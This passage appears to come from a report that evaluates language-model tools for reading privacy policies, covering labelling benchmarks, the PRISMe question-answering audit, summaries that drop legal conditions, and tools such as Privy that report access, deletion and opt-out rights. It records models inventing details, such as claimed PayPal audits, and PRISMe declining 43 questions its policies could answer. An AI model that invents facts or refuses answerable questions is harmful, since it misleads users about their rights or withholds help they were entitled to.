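Aryal and colleagues also tried moving the fixed part of the instructions into a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives separately from the policy. They concluded that this barely mattered, but in their figures GPT's precision on contradictions with the simple prompt rose from 9.1% (4 right out of 44) to 19.6% (10 out of 51). That difference could easily be due to chance, as could most differences between prompts on this task.

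An ordinary user's request would be closer to the simple prompt, and probably vaguer, so the lower scores are a better guide to what a person gets from typing a question into a chatbot. A company that builds a tool, however, can write the definitions once for all its users.

The older tools still have a few advantages. They run on a laptop at no cost per policy, whereas the language model experiments cost about $350 for a handful of policies. When an older tool fails, a developer can trace the failure to a particular rule. PoliGraph's tally of practices also had a precision of 98.2%, higher than any language model's, although it found only half of the practices in the policies. Aryal and colleagues recommend combining the two, with language models handling the difficult sentences.

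### Where the 97% came from

The 97% is from Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyGPT*, who had three language models sort OPP-115 segments. GPT-4 reached 97%, GPT-3.5 92% and Anthropic's Claude 2 81%. Their test was easier than Aryal and colleagues' in four ways:

- **The input.** GPT-4 received one ready-made segment at a time, so it did not have to search a policy for relevant passages.
- **The task.** It chose the single best category and filled in no attributes.
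- **The marking.** An answer was right if any of the three law students had chosen that category.
- **The leftovers.** If the students had labelled a segment "other" and the model put it elsewhere, the researchers left the segment out of the score.

The marking rule can change whether a model's answer counts as correct. Suppose one student labels a segment as first-party collection, another as first-party collection and user choice, and a third as third-party sharing. Under *PolicyGPT*'s rule, a model is right if it names any of these three categories. If the reference is the majority's view, only first-party collection is right. A model that has to name every category in a passage, rather than just one, can also make the error of leaving one out.

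Goknil, Gelderblom and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policy Analysis through Prompt Engineering for LLMs*, criticised the rule as lenient. They used the majority's labels on the same 115 policies and got F1 scores of about 0.8 from GPT and Llama models. Their prompts and some of their models also differed, so the change in marking may not explain the whole drop. Their result is still strikingly close to the best score from 2026.

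*PolicyGPT* also included a stricter test on sentences from the policies of 304 mobile apps. Each sentence had one label that the annotators had agreed on, and GPT-4's accuracy was 87%. But the researchers first discarded every sentence labelled "other", which was 30,699 of 36,610, or 84%. A tool that reads a real policy has to decide for itself which sentences matter, and this is a large part of its job.

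*Thomson* (2026), an August paper on further training of leading AI models, still uses OPP-115. It turns nine of the ten categories into yes-or-no questions about single segments, such as whether a clause describes how long the company stores user information. This is a third task based on the same labels, and its scores are not comparable with those from the other two. The labels have been publicly available since 2016, so newer models may also have seen some of the answers during training.

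### What an average hides

In the test on app policies, GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.84 across ten categories. It was 0.95 for the right to lodge a complaint but only 0.55 for the right of access, because precision there was 0.40. This means that six in ten sentences GPT-4 labelled as describing the right of access did not describe it. In a tool for consumers, each such error could falsely assure users that a policy includes this right.

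A micro average can hide poor performance on a rare category because it pools all the labels, so the common categories dominate. A macro average gives each category the same weight, so one bad score out of ten visibly lowers the result. In OPP-115, first-party collection and third-party sharing make up 61% of the practices that its student annotators marked, while access, editing and deletion make up 3%. A tool could miss every passage about accessing, editing or deleting data and lose only about three points of micro-averaged recall.

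A classifier's performance can vary widely between categories. Wilson and colleagues' own classifier had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.66 in 2016, but its F1 was 1.0 for Do Not Track and 0.12 for data retention. The 79.4% from 2026 covers only the two most common categories, so we can't use it to judge how well GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would label the other eight.

The choice of model also matters more in some categories than in others. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), which used language models to compare Android apps' policies with the data-safety labels in Google's app store, found that the choice mattered particularly for statements about sharing. Aryal and colleagues' scores partly support this. With the simple prompt, Gemini led GPT by 11.8 points on sharing and 6.6 on collection, but adding definitions reduced the lead on sharing to about one point.

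*Disclosure Divergence* judged the extraction accurate enough for aggregate measurements, which is a lower standard than a user needs. Across thousands of policies, a practice that the model wrongly reports in one can offset a practice that it misses in another, but this does not help a person who asks about one shop.

### When the experts disagree

Aryal and colleagues compared the models' F1 scores with the law students' kappa of 0.76 and concluded that the best model was above the human level on third-party sharing and slightly below it on first-party collection. But kappa and F1 are different measures. If two students each put the first-party label on 27 of 100 segments, roughly the real proportion, a kappa of 0.76 means that they chose about 22 of the same segments, which gives an F1 of 0.82. The same calculation for third-party sharing gives 0.81. On this rough estimate, Gemini's 84.9%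 for sharing is still at the human level, but its 74.5% for collection is further below it than Aryal and colleagues thought.

No tool could have scored 100% against all three students, because they did not agree with each other. Disagreement between human labellers also limits models' scores outside privacy research. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 language models on texts that three people had labelled. It compared each model with one person at a time, and split the texts by whether the other two had agreed. In the studies with lower reliability, the models' agreement with the remaining person was about 0.81 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.65 where they did not. Much apparent model error therefore comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions.

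Some of the disagreement is human error. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* sorted the disagreements between its researchers and a language model into four kinds: human mistakes, model mistakes, and cases where the model read the text more loosely or more strictly than the humans did. The researchers missed a statement of how long one shop kept data because it was in the policy's introduction. Another policy offered to delete the details of customers who disagreed with a change to it. Whether that counts as a right to deletion depends on how strictly it is read, since it applies only to customers who reject a change.

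A better test would have someone judge the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. Tang and colleagues, who labelled 10,000 policies with GPT-5.1 (and are not the group behind *PolicyGPT*), did this in September 2026. Two of the researchers labelled passages that the model had extracted, without seeing its labels. Their agreement with the model ranged from 52% on the purpose of sharing to 98.5% on whether a statement applied only to anonymised data. When one disagreed with the model, the other chose between the two answers blind. These choices significantly favoured the model in four of the 17 types of label and the human in none.

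If a company shares data to measure how well its advertisements work, the purpose could be advertising, analytics or both. Because some passages fit more than one category, an agreement rate of 52% did not mean that the model was wrong half the time.

This is the best evidence that a recent model labels passages about as well as a trained person, but the test measured precision but not recall. The judges saw only passages that GPT-5.1 had picked out, nearly all of which were valid, and did not search the policies for passages it had missed. Some omissions had nothing to do with reading ability, because OpenAI's content filter blocked the output on at least one topic for 699 of the 10,000 websites. A user of such a tool could easily take a missing result to mean that the policy doesn't address the topic.

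Other ways of checking a model's labels are weaker. Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues (2026), in *LADFA*, doubted that OPP-115's labels alone suit modern policies, and had three experts rate a model's output on the policies of ten apps for connected cars. Average ratings for most tasks were between 6 and 7 out of 7. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at it independently. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) had three models from different companies label policies, and they were unanimous 78.3% of the time. Models can share a mistake, though, and the paper itself warns against treating their agreement like agreement among experts.

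Nobody seems to have published a labelling test of the models released in late 2026. The September study used GPT-5.1, an older model than the GPT-5.2 that Aryal and colleagues had already used. Newer models will probably miss fewer of the remarks scattered through a policy, which would raise recall. They have less room to improve on passages where the three law students disagreed, since no single label would match all three students' labels.

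### Comparing a policy with a person's preferences

PoliAnalyzer, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, translates privacy policies into formal code to work out whether a user would object to a practice, which is not clear from a label such as "third-party sharing". Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o go through the policy line by line and pick out the data, the purpose and the parties involved. They match the data and purposes to a standard vocabulary and link the pieces into statements about what the company does. A logic program then checks these statements against the user's preferences, which are in the same formal language.

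From the invented shop's policy, the language model would extract roughly that the shop gives email addresses to a third party for advertising. A user might have a rule against giving contact details to third parties for that purpose. The vocabulary classes an email address as a contact detail, so the logic program reports a conflict and shows the policy sentence that caused it. The comparison itself is exact and repeatable, and the user has to state a preference only once for all websites.

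Zhao and colleagues wrote 23 sets of preferences based on earlier research and compared them with the policies of 100 popular sites. Of 13,205 segments, 3,421 described a data practice, and 636 (the 4.8% mentioned earlier) conflicted with at least one set. The most common conflict, found at 70% of the sites, was over sharing location data with third parties. PoliAnalyzer counted these passages as conflicts even when they let users refuse, as the invented shop's does.

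The logic program can only use what the language model extracts. Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher for most extraction tasks, but on segments that contained something to extract, the best version of the model for each task scored between 0.54 and 0.79. The overall scores are higher because most segments contain nothing relevant, and the models were very good at recognising that. The lowest score, 0.54, was for identifying the parties, which the system relies on to distinguish the shop from its advertising partners.

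If the model misses a statement about sharing, the logic program finds no conflict and the user is falsely reassured. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some sites may appear to have few conflicts only because extraction failed. So the 4.8% could be too low, and someone who read only the flagged passages might miss the one they cared about.

### Judging policies against the law

The chatbots in the Auckland test had a different task, judging whether a policy meets a legal standard. In *Harnessing Generative AI for Enhancing User Privacy Awareness*, Mukherjee and Gutierrez (2025) assessed the privacy statements of 15 websites against the principles in New Zealand's Privacy Act, then compared their findings with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The websites came from finance, education, government, entertainment and healthcare.

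According to AUT, the three chatbots agreed with the human findings about 75% of the time on average. Claude did best, at over 85%, which implies an average of about 70% for the other two. These "accuracy" figures measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the law, and a court or the privacy regulator might read it differently.

Mukherjee and Gutierrez conclude that people can have a high level of trust in the tools if they know the tools can make mistakes. That seems too generous, because an average of 75% means that a chatbot differed from the researchers on one finding in four, and a user can't tell which one. Gutierrez is more cautious in AUT's account, warning that the tools may answer probing questions unreliably, for example by giving wrong information about the fines for breaking the Privacy Act. A labelling test would not detect that error, because it only lets the tool choose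 from a list of categories.

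## Answering questions and writing summaries

Answers and summaries in a model's own words leave more room for error than labels do. The most detailed audit of a tool that answers questions about privacy policies found problems in about one in six answers. Retrieval made the answers much more reliable, but the tool then declined to answer many questions that it could have answered from the policy.

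### From a policy to an answer

The simplest method is to give the model the whole policy. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the privacy policy of IEEE, a professional association for engineers. Each prompt contained a short instruction, the policy between two markers, and one question.

The model splits all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the more likely ones. A mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the prompt counts in that calculation, so the wording of the question influences which clauses of the policy affect the reply most. Patterns from the model's training also affect the probabilities. If a policy doesn't explain why a company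 collects phone numbers, the most likely next words may be the reason that other companies give.

Length is rarely an obstacle. The longest policy that Freiberger and colleagues came across while testing their own tool was PayPal's, at 41,249 tokens, and GPT-4o can take in about three times as much. They later added retrieval anyway, to tie the answers more closely to the text. Their version has five steps:

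1. A program splits the policy into passages, each on one subject.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The same model converts the user's question, and the program measures how similar it is to each passage.
4. The program picks up to four passages with a similarity score of at least 0.5.
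5. The language model receives those passages and the question, with instructions to decline if the passages don't support an answer.

A user can check an answer against four passages far more easily than against a whole policy. But the search that selects the passages can miss a relevant clause, and four passages may be too few for a broad question like "What rights do I have?"

### Problems in 368 answers

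*A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (2026) mentions PolicyQA and GenAIPABench, which are test sets for questions about privacy policies, and notes that reliability remains a concern. Freiberger and colleagues instead checked the answers that their own tool, PRISMe, had given to its users. PRISMe is a Chrome extension that rates a site's policy with a coloured smiley and answers questions in a chat window. In a lab study, 22 people asked it 368 questions, some their own and some suggested by PRISMe. To answer each one, GPT-4o had the whole policy, or as much of it as PRISMe had managed to download.

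The researchers read all 368 replies and found six kinds of error by the model.

| Error | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 12 | When a user asked how the policy communicated something, the reply was: "This is explained in the privacy policy under the relevant sections." |
| Echoed marketing language | 12 | "Your data is mainly shared within TikTok and with trusted partners" |
| Generic answer | 8 | Users can withdraw consent "by changing certain settings in their account or by contacting customer service". |
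| Hallucination | 5 | "Yes, PayPal undergoes external audits and reviews", with details that the policy did not contain |
| Misread question | 4 | A user wanted the complete list of rating categories, and the model offered to "summarize the most important categories". |
| Mixed signals | 2 | The model answered "No" when a user asked whether PayPal collects only necessary data, then mentioned measures to ensure exactly that. |

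That makes 43 errors. Another 17 replies fell short because of the text the model received. PRISMe had downloaded only part of four policies, which affected 13 replies. For the other four replies, it had passed on plain text without the web page's links and layout, so the model could not, for example, give a user the link to a data request form. If no reply was counted twice, 60 of the 368 replies (16%) had a problem.

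Hallucinations were less common than omissions or borrowed marketing language. The PayPal error is easy to recognise for anyone who checks the policy. "Trusted partners" is harder to object to because TikTok does use the phrase, but its policy never defined who the partners were, so a user who wanted to know where TikTok sends data got only the company's own description of the recipients.

The count of five hallucinations also rests on a lenient definition. When a policy lacked the information, the model sometimes answered from general knowledge without telling the user. Freiberger and colleagues did not count this as hallucination if the statement was correct and the policy did not contradict it, and they do not report how often it happened. Such an answer can be true of companies in general without telling the user anything about the company they asked about.

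### The same questions with retrieval

After the study, Freiberger and colleagues added retrieval to PRISMe and asked it 339 of the questions again, leaving out the 29 that referred back to earlier parts of a conversation.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 185 |
| Answered with an error or other problem | 11 |
| Declined: the policy did not cover the question | 45 |
| Declined: the policy was vague or only implied an answer | 42 |
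| Declined: PRISMe had only part of the policy | 13 |
| Declined: the search missed the answer, or the question needed the whole policy | 43 |

PRISMe answered 196 questions, and 11 of those answers (5.6%) had a problem. It declined to answer the other 143, or 42% of the total, though 43 of those (30%) could have been answered from the policy. For instance, one user asked about security measures, but the search missed the passage in the policy that listed "firewalls, data encryption, and access controls".

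PRISMe failed users slightly more often with retrieval (67 of 339 replies, or 20%) than without it (60 of 368, or 16%). The 67 failures were the 11 flawed answers, the 43 withheld ones and the 13 refusals caused by incomplete text. But 56 of them were refusals, which do less harm than an invention like the one about PayPal's audits. In 40 cases, the answers were also noticeably more specific than they had been without retrieval.

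None of the 196 answers contained a hallucination, but the sample is too small to support Freiberger and colleagues' description of the problem as eliminated. Zero in 196 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the rate without retrieval was only 1.4%. Better evidence is that the questions that had produced hallucinations the first time no longer did. For example, PRISMe now declined to answer "Who are trusted partners?" One answer was still factually wrong because the model drew a false conclusion from the correct passage. Five more were incomplete because the search had not found every right or every third party in the policy.

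The same people built PRISMe, judged its answers and decided which refusals were justified. Their decisions about refusals affect the results most. They counted all 42 refusals where the policy was vague as justified, such as a refusal to say how a company makes sure it collects only necessary data. Arguably a better reply would have been that the company claims to do this but doesn't explain how. If half of those 42 questions deserved such a reply, the share of refusals that withheld something useful would rise from 30% to about 45%.

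The re-run changed both the model's instructions and the text it received, so it is unclear which change stopped the inventions. Every policy in the study fitted into GPT-4o's input, so a tool could give the model the whole policy and still instruct it to quote a passage for every claim or decline to answer. That might prevent most of the inventions without the 43 misses. Freiberger and colleagues propose something similar for questions that need the whole policy, but they don't report testing it.

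### How the question shapes the answer

Dewri sorts the ways in which a model's answer can depart from a policy into four groups:

- Accuracy: the answer misstates the policy or draws a wrong conclusion from it.
- Completeness: it leaves out a right, a condition or a detail.
- Clarity: it keeps the policy's vague terms, or treats a statement of good intentions as a description of what the company does.
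- Representation: it exaggerates or oversimplifies. It may strengthen "might" to "will", or take a mention of the GDPR as proof that the company complies with it.

The examples come from GPT-4o's answers about IEEE's policy. When asked whether a user could opt out of data collection, the model said they could, by using the unsubscribe link in IEEE's messages. The policy lets people edit their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't mention any way to stop the collection. The answer is a false assurance, and a user is unlikely to notice the error because the emails would stop while IEEE went on collecting data.

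Another question was whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase data under the GDPR. The answer began with "Yes" and explained where to send the request, but it left out the exceptions, such as data that an organisation must keep to meet a legal obligation. When Dewri added the sentence "Provide a comprehensive answer", the answer included the exceptions. They come from Article 17 of the GDPR and not from IEEE's policy, so strict retrieval, which prevents inventions by limiting a tool to passages of the policy, would have excluded them.

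Small changes in wording also improved other answers. Dewri asked for the purpose of each of the 18 types of data that IEEE collects, and the model gave plausible purposes for emergency contacts and location data, although the policy states none. When Dewri added the word "explicitly" to the question, the model marked both as having no stated purpose. When asked what IEEE shares with third parties, the model mostly explained why IEEE shares data. When told to read every paragraph and list the items, it listed more of them, but not all.

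Dewri chose these four questions about one policy to illustrate problems, so they can't show how common the problems are. The remedies are also less useful than they look, because a user who gets a fluent "Yes" doesn't know that anything is missing. Dewri knew which exception was missing and could tell when a new prompt had produced it.

A question can also be too exact. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* records 40 cases in which the model was stricter than the human researchers, and 31 of them concerned the right to a copy of one's data. The researchers accepted a policy that promised a copy even if it didn't say the copy would be "in a readable and clear format", but the model apparently often answered no because those words were missing.

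### Summaries and the small words

Most omissions from a summary are harmless, but a summary causes problems when it keeps a statement and drops the condition attached to it. For example, a shop's privacy policy might say, "We do not delete order records except where required by law, may remove your reviews if you ask, and do not share your email address with advertisers unless you accept marketing cookies."

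| Words lost | The summary | What the clause means for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "except where required by law" | The shop does not delete order records. | If the law gives the customer a right to deletion, the shop must delete them. |
| "may" | The shop removes your reviews if you ask. | The shop can refuse. |
| "unless you accept marketing cookies" | The shop does not share your email address with advertisers. | If the customer clicked "accept", it can. |

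Each summary gives some users the wrong answer because it leaves out a condition. If it omits the exception to a refusal, the users covered by that exception miss a right they have. Omitting the exception to a promise makes users believe the promise applies to them when it doesn't. If the summary drops the word "may", something the shop can choose to do reads as something it has committed to do.

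Netflix's terms state that payments are non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". GPT-4's simplified version, that Netflix can't refund payments, is wrong wherever the law requires a refund.

In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2023) had several language models simplify consumer contracts and privacy policies. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, the models shortened the texts by 49% and brought them from a college reading level to a fifth-grade level (about age ten) "without compromising too much of the essential information". Another version of the abstract reports a 66.9% reduction and a saving of nearly 15 minutes in reading time, so the figure evidently changed between drafts.

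The fifth-grade claim has lost a condition of its own. A summary of the chapter on Arbel's website (2024) reports that the original contracts needed 10 to 14 years of schooling, and that the models lowered this by only 1.47 grades on average. The best one, Anthropic's Claude-001, got down to a grade of 5.4, while some made the text harder to read. (The website's summary is itself machine-generated, so its details also need some caution.)

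Arbel and Becher then examined how GPT-4 had simplified individual clauses. In a section of Airbnb's privacy policy on data from other sources, it halved the word count and lowered the reading level from college to sixth or seventh grade, but it left out the sharing of friend lists and was misleading about consent to background checks. Its version of the Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause omitted the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies. Amazon's terms put the risk of loss on the buyer once a parcel is with the carrier, but GPT-4 wrote that the goods "are yours once we give them to the carrier", which makes the term sound favourable to the buyer.

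They also listed 11 traps for customers in Spotify's terms and checked whether summaries by ChatGPT and Claude mentioned them. Both models caught most of the traps but missed different ones, so a user could learn about more of them by asking two models.

Arbel and Becher conclude that the tools can't replace a lawyer but are an improvement for everyday contracts, which people otherwise don't read at all. That is fair for someone who wants a general idea of the terms, but less clear for someone with a specific problem. A Netflix customer who had read nothing might have asked for a refund, while one who trusted the summary would not have asked.

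All of these models are from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones write much better prose but don't necessarily keep more of the conditions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The newest models tested, including ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were from early 2025. Although scientific findings differ from privacy clauses, extending a result from the patients in one trial to patients in general is much the same mistake as dropping "where required by law" from a clause.

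*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows that language models still made errors of detail in summaries in June 2026. It includes a summary by one of Google's Gemini models of a paper about bias in automated grading. That paper found that models inflate the scores they give their own writing for coherence and conciseness. Gemini's summary instead named informativeness and faithfulness, which the paper had contrasted with matters of form. The sentence reads well, and a reader would need the original paper to notice the error.

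### Summaries by lawyers

Researchers need good reference summaries to measure how often other summaries lose something important. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a large set in *APPSI-139*. They collected the privacy policies of 139 popular apps, as they stood in October 2023, and split them into 30,877 sentences. Five annotators with law degrees and lawyers' certificates marked the important sentences, sorted them by topic and flagged those that involved sensitive data or legal risk. They also rewrote 15,692 sentences in plain English, cutting the average length from 27 words to 20.

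Zhu and colleagues used this material to train a small system that picks out important sentences and rewrites them. They compared its rewrites, and those of four general models, with the lawyers' versions. One measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The score is usually twice the length of that series, divided by the total number of words in both texts. The new system scored 0.69, and the general models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, scored between 0.42 and 0.48.

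The comparison favours the new system, which had learned from other rewrites by the same lawyers and so had picked up their phrasing. ROUGE-L also rewards shared words whether or not the meaning survives. Suppose a lawyer rewrites part of the invented clause as "The shop does not share your email address with advertisers unless you accept marketing cookies", which is 15 words long. Two summaries might score as follows:

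- "The shop does not share your email address with advertisers" has 10 words, all of them in the lawyer's version. It scores 2 × 10 ÷ 25 = 0.80.
- "Advertisers can get your email address only if you accept marketing cookies" has 12 words, and the longest shared series is 7. It scores 2 × 7 ÷ 27 = 0.52.

The first summary is false for every customer who accepted the cookies, and it beats the second, which is true.

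Zhu and colleagues' system also came first on two measures that compare meaning as well as wording. But *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which deals with French insurance contracts, points out that none of the available measures specifically tested whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning. A reader may understand the simple version in a way that would not hold in court, which the paper calls a "legal gap". *JUDGEBERT* trains a measure to detect such gaps, using people's judgements of pairs of sentences. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for privacy policies in English.

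In a survey by Zhu and colleagues, 53 university-educated people saw ten paragraphs from privacy policies, each with four summaries, and picked the most readable summary of each. They chose the one from Zhu and colleagues' own system 39% of the time, against 25% each for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o and 11% for Kimi. The instructions mentioned completeness and fidelity, but a layperson who prefers the smoothest summary may not notice that it leaves out an exception. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can overlook key information. In a sample summary they print, the section on how users can manage their data states that nothing was found, which may only mean that the system missed the passage.

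Summaries can also direct readers to the original text. *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) used GPT-4o to write one-sentence summaries of terms of service and linked each to its source clause, since only the original wording is legally binding. The tool also explains difficult phrases with definitions and invented scenarios. The researchers checked 113 scenarios themselves and found one wrong. The terms stated that users don't gain ownership of what they download, but the scenario warned that they might lose ownership of what they upload. A careful reader could spot this error by comparing the scenario with the clause shown alongside it.

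Huang and colleagues limited each summary to 12 words. A summary that short can still include a policy's conditions, since the true summary of the shop's promise about advertisers is 12 words long.

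## Reporting the rights to access, delete and opt out

Conditions matter most when a person wants to use a legal right. A shop may have to delete one customer's data but not another's because they live in different states, and it may still keep the first customer's order records for tax reasons. Recent tools find most of the rights that a policy mentions and rarely report one that it doesn't. Researchers have barely tested whether the tools can identify which of those rights a particular person has, which often depends on facts that are not in the policy.

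### What a tool has to get right

An answer about a legal right has to cover whether the right exists, who has it, what it applies to, its exceptions, and how a person can use it and by when. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a consumer guide updated in August 2026, explains most of this for California.

Only California residents have rights under the CCPA, and they keep those rights while temporarily outside the state. The law applies to for-profit companies that do business in California and meet at least one of three conditions: they have annual revenue above $25 million; they buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 residents or households; or they earn at least half of their revenue from selling residents' data. Charities and public bodies are generally exempt. A small shop's policy is unlikely to include its revenue or customer numbers,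 so a tool often can't determine from the text whether the law applies.

| | Access ("right to know") | Deletion | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The data, its sources, the reasons for using it and the kinds of company that receive it | Data that the business collected from the person, including copies held by its service providers | Sale of the data, and sharing it for advertising based on activity across websites |
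| Common exceptions | Excessive requests; passwords and social security numbers | Data needed to finish an order, prevent fraud or obey another law | Sales needed to obey another law or pursue a legal claim; public records |
| Proof of identity | Required | Required | Not allowed |
| Deadline | 45 days, or 90 if the business gives notice | 45 days, or 90 if the business gives notice | 15 business days |

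Access and deletion requests require proof of identity because a stranger could otherwise steal or destroy someone else's data. A false opt-out does little damage, so the business may ask only for enough information to find the right person's data. Requests must also go through a channel the business has chosen for them, which may not be its usual customer-service address.

According to Margau's *Handling Deletion Requests Under the CCPA*, a guide from the compliance-software company Clym, a law signed in September 2026 will, from 1 January 2027, extend the right to deletion to data that a business obtained about a person from other sources, such as data brokers. A policy that described the right correctly in December could therefore understate it in January, and so could a model trained on the old rule.

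The GDPR applies to companies based in the EU and to companies elsewhere that have customers there, so a Californian may have GDPR rights against a French shop. It also grants rights to access and deletion, with some exceptions. GPT-4o left out the exception for legal obligations in its answer about IEEE. Birrell and colleagues give the GDPR's deadline for responding to access requests as 30 days.

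In California, a business may sell an adult's data until the person objects, but in the EU it needs one of the GDPR's legal bases before it can process the data at all. A European who asks how to opt out of the sale of their data should therefore be told about withdrawing consent and objecting to the processing. A tool that looked only for a Californian "do not sell" link might find none and wrongly answer that the person has no choice.

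### When the policy leaves out a right

A company can't remove a legal right by leaving it out of its privacy policy. Even a contract in which Californians agree to waive their CCPA rights is unenforceable under that law. A tool that reads only the policy can therefore report it accurately and still mislead users about their rights.

Privacy policies fairly often omit these rights. *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale* (Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li, 2025) compared the policies of 4,896 websites with the GDPR and nine US state laws. All ten laws grant rights of access and deletion, and the nine state laws also let people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and profiling. The researchers reduced the laws to 34 clauses that a policy might need and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to look for each one. The model found the right of access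 in 79% of sites' policies, the right to deletion in 80% and the right to opt out in 76%.

Some of the remaining sites are probably too small for these laws to cover. But the sample included 760 of the 1,000 largest US companies, and each of the three rights was missing from 11% or 12% of their policies. Companies of that size far exceed California's revenue threshold, so most of those that do business there probably have to give Californians these rights anyway.

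A few of the apparent omissions will be the model's mistakes, though it recognised the relevant passages well. Xie and colleagues gave it segments of at most 1,000 tokens, because it often missed clauses when given a whole policy. On passages that people had labelled, its F1 score was 0.91 and 0.94 for access (in two sets of policies), 0.97 for deletion and 0.92 for opting out. Earlier methods had scored between 0.40 and 0.74 on the same tasks.

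Those scores come from balanced tests, in which half the passages described the right in question. In a real policy, nearly every passage is about something else, and each one could cause a false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of irrelevant passages, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of reporting an opt-out in a 20-passage policy that offered none. Llama's false-alarm rate must have been much lower for some clauses, since it reported one rare disclosure, about selling the data of under-16s, in only 3% of policies.

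Xie and colleagues did not judge whether each policy complied with the law, because they would have had to work out which laws applied to each site. A consumer tool can't leave that question aside as a survey of the web can. If the invented shop's policy doesn't mention deletion, the answer "the policy does not cover this" is accurate, but a user could easily think it means they can't have their data deleted. A better answer would add that a Californian can still ask for deletion if the shop is large enough for the CCPA to apply.

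Birrell and colleagues report that many companies honour access requests wherever the person lives. Someone in a state without a privacy law may therefore still get a copy of their data. A tool should describe this as something the company offers rather than a legal right.

### Privy's results on 14 websites

*Privy* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) describes a Chrome extension of the same name that finds the rights in a site's privacy policy and helps people use them. Privy locates the policy, uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to pick out the rights, and displays each as a button, or "action label". When the user clicks one, Privy supplies a link, drafts an email or highlights where to click on the site, depending on the policy's instructions.

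To test the first step, a researcher read the policies of 14 popular websites, including Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and WebMD, and listed 185 rights. Privy produced 145 labels, and all but two matched a right on the list. Its precision averaged 0.979 across the sites, and its recall averaged 0.813. The recall for each site implies that Privy found about 151 of the 185 rights. It found every right in the Amazon and Walmart policies but did worst on Airbnb's, where it found four of nine, probably because that policy is spread over several documents that refer to one another.

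Most of the missed rights fell into three groups:

- rights that need no action from the user, such as the right not to suffer discrimination for making a request
- detailed settings, such as Reddit's controls for cookies and location
- rights under other laws, such as the right of WebMD's European users to withdraw consent

Sun and colleagues consider these omissions minor, but the right to withdraw consent matters a great deal to a European who reads about an illness on WebMD, even if it means little to a Californian. They acknowledge that Privy also missed a few central Californian rights, notably the right to correct data on Facebook. They do not report recall separately for access, deletion and opting out, so it is unclear how often Privy missed those rights.

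A separate table in the paper breaks down the results by right, but it measures whether Privy's directions worked. An evaluator followed the directions on each site and recorded whether they led to the expected end point.

| Task | Attempts | Completed | Partly completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 14 | 14 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Deletion | 14 | 13 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Opt-out | 13 | 13 | 0 | 2.4 |
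| Correction | 13 | 12 | 1 | 3.1 |

On Facebook, Privy went back and forth between two menus without finding the option to delete data. On Netflix, it kept recommending a link that led back to the homepage. The other 52 tasks succeeded, even though sites hide these controls in many different places. But a completed deletion task shows only that the evaluator got to the right place, and the company might still refuse or ignore the request. The samples are also small. Even 13 successes in 13 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a fifth.

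The list of 185 rights came from the policies. If a policy omitted a right that California grants, Privy could omit it too without lowering its recall. The test also did not vary where the user lived, so it can't show whether Privy would list Californian rights for someone in Ohio.

Sun and colleagues also watched 15 people try to use their rights, first alone and then, after a short demonstration, with Privy. On YouTube, people at every level of experience failed without help, including one with formal privacy training. With Privy, all 15 completed at least one task. Practice from the first attempt and the demonstration may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Four of the 15 doubted that companies would honour the requests.

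### How a tool can get each right wrong

In the invented examples below, the user lives in California and the CCPA covers the shop, except where the table gives other facts.

| Right | Error | The tool's answer | The facts | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | False assurance | "You can get a copy of your data." | The user lives in Ohio, and the shop offers copies only to Californians. | Sends a request, which the shop refuses |
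| Access | Missed right | "You can't see the data the shop holds." | The policy is silent, but the CCPA grants the right. | Never asks |
| Access | Wrong scope | "You would get only your name and address." | The right also covers purchases, browsing and guesses about the user's interests. | Decides that a request isn't worth the trouble |
| Access | Wrong procedure | "Ask in the customer-service chat." | The policy names a web form. | Waits weeks for a reply to a request that the shop never logged |
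| Deletion | False assurance | "You can have your details erased later." | The shop belongs to an exempt charity that doesn't offer deletion. | Provides more details than they otherwise would |
| Deletion | Missed right | "The shop keeps your data for as long as it needs it." | The user can ask for deletion. | Closes the account and leaves the data behind |
| Deletion | Wrong scope | "The shop will erase everything." | It may keep order records for tax purposes. | Assumes that no trace of a sensitive purchase remains |
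| Deletion | Wrong procedure | "Delete the app." | The shop erases data only after a verified request. | Removes the app while the data stays on the shop's computers |
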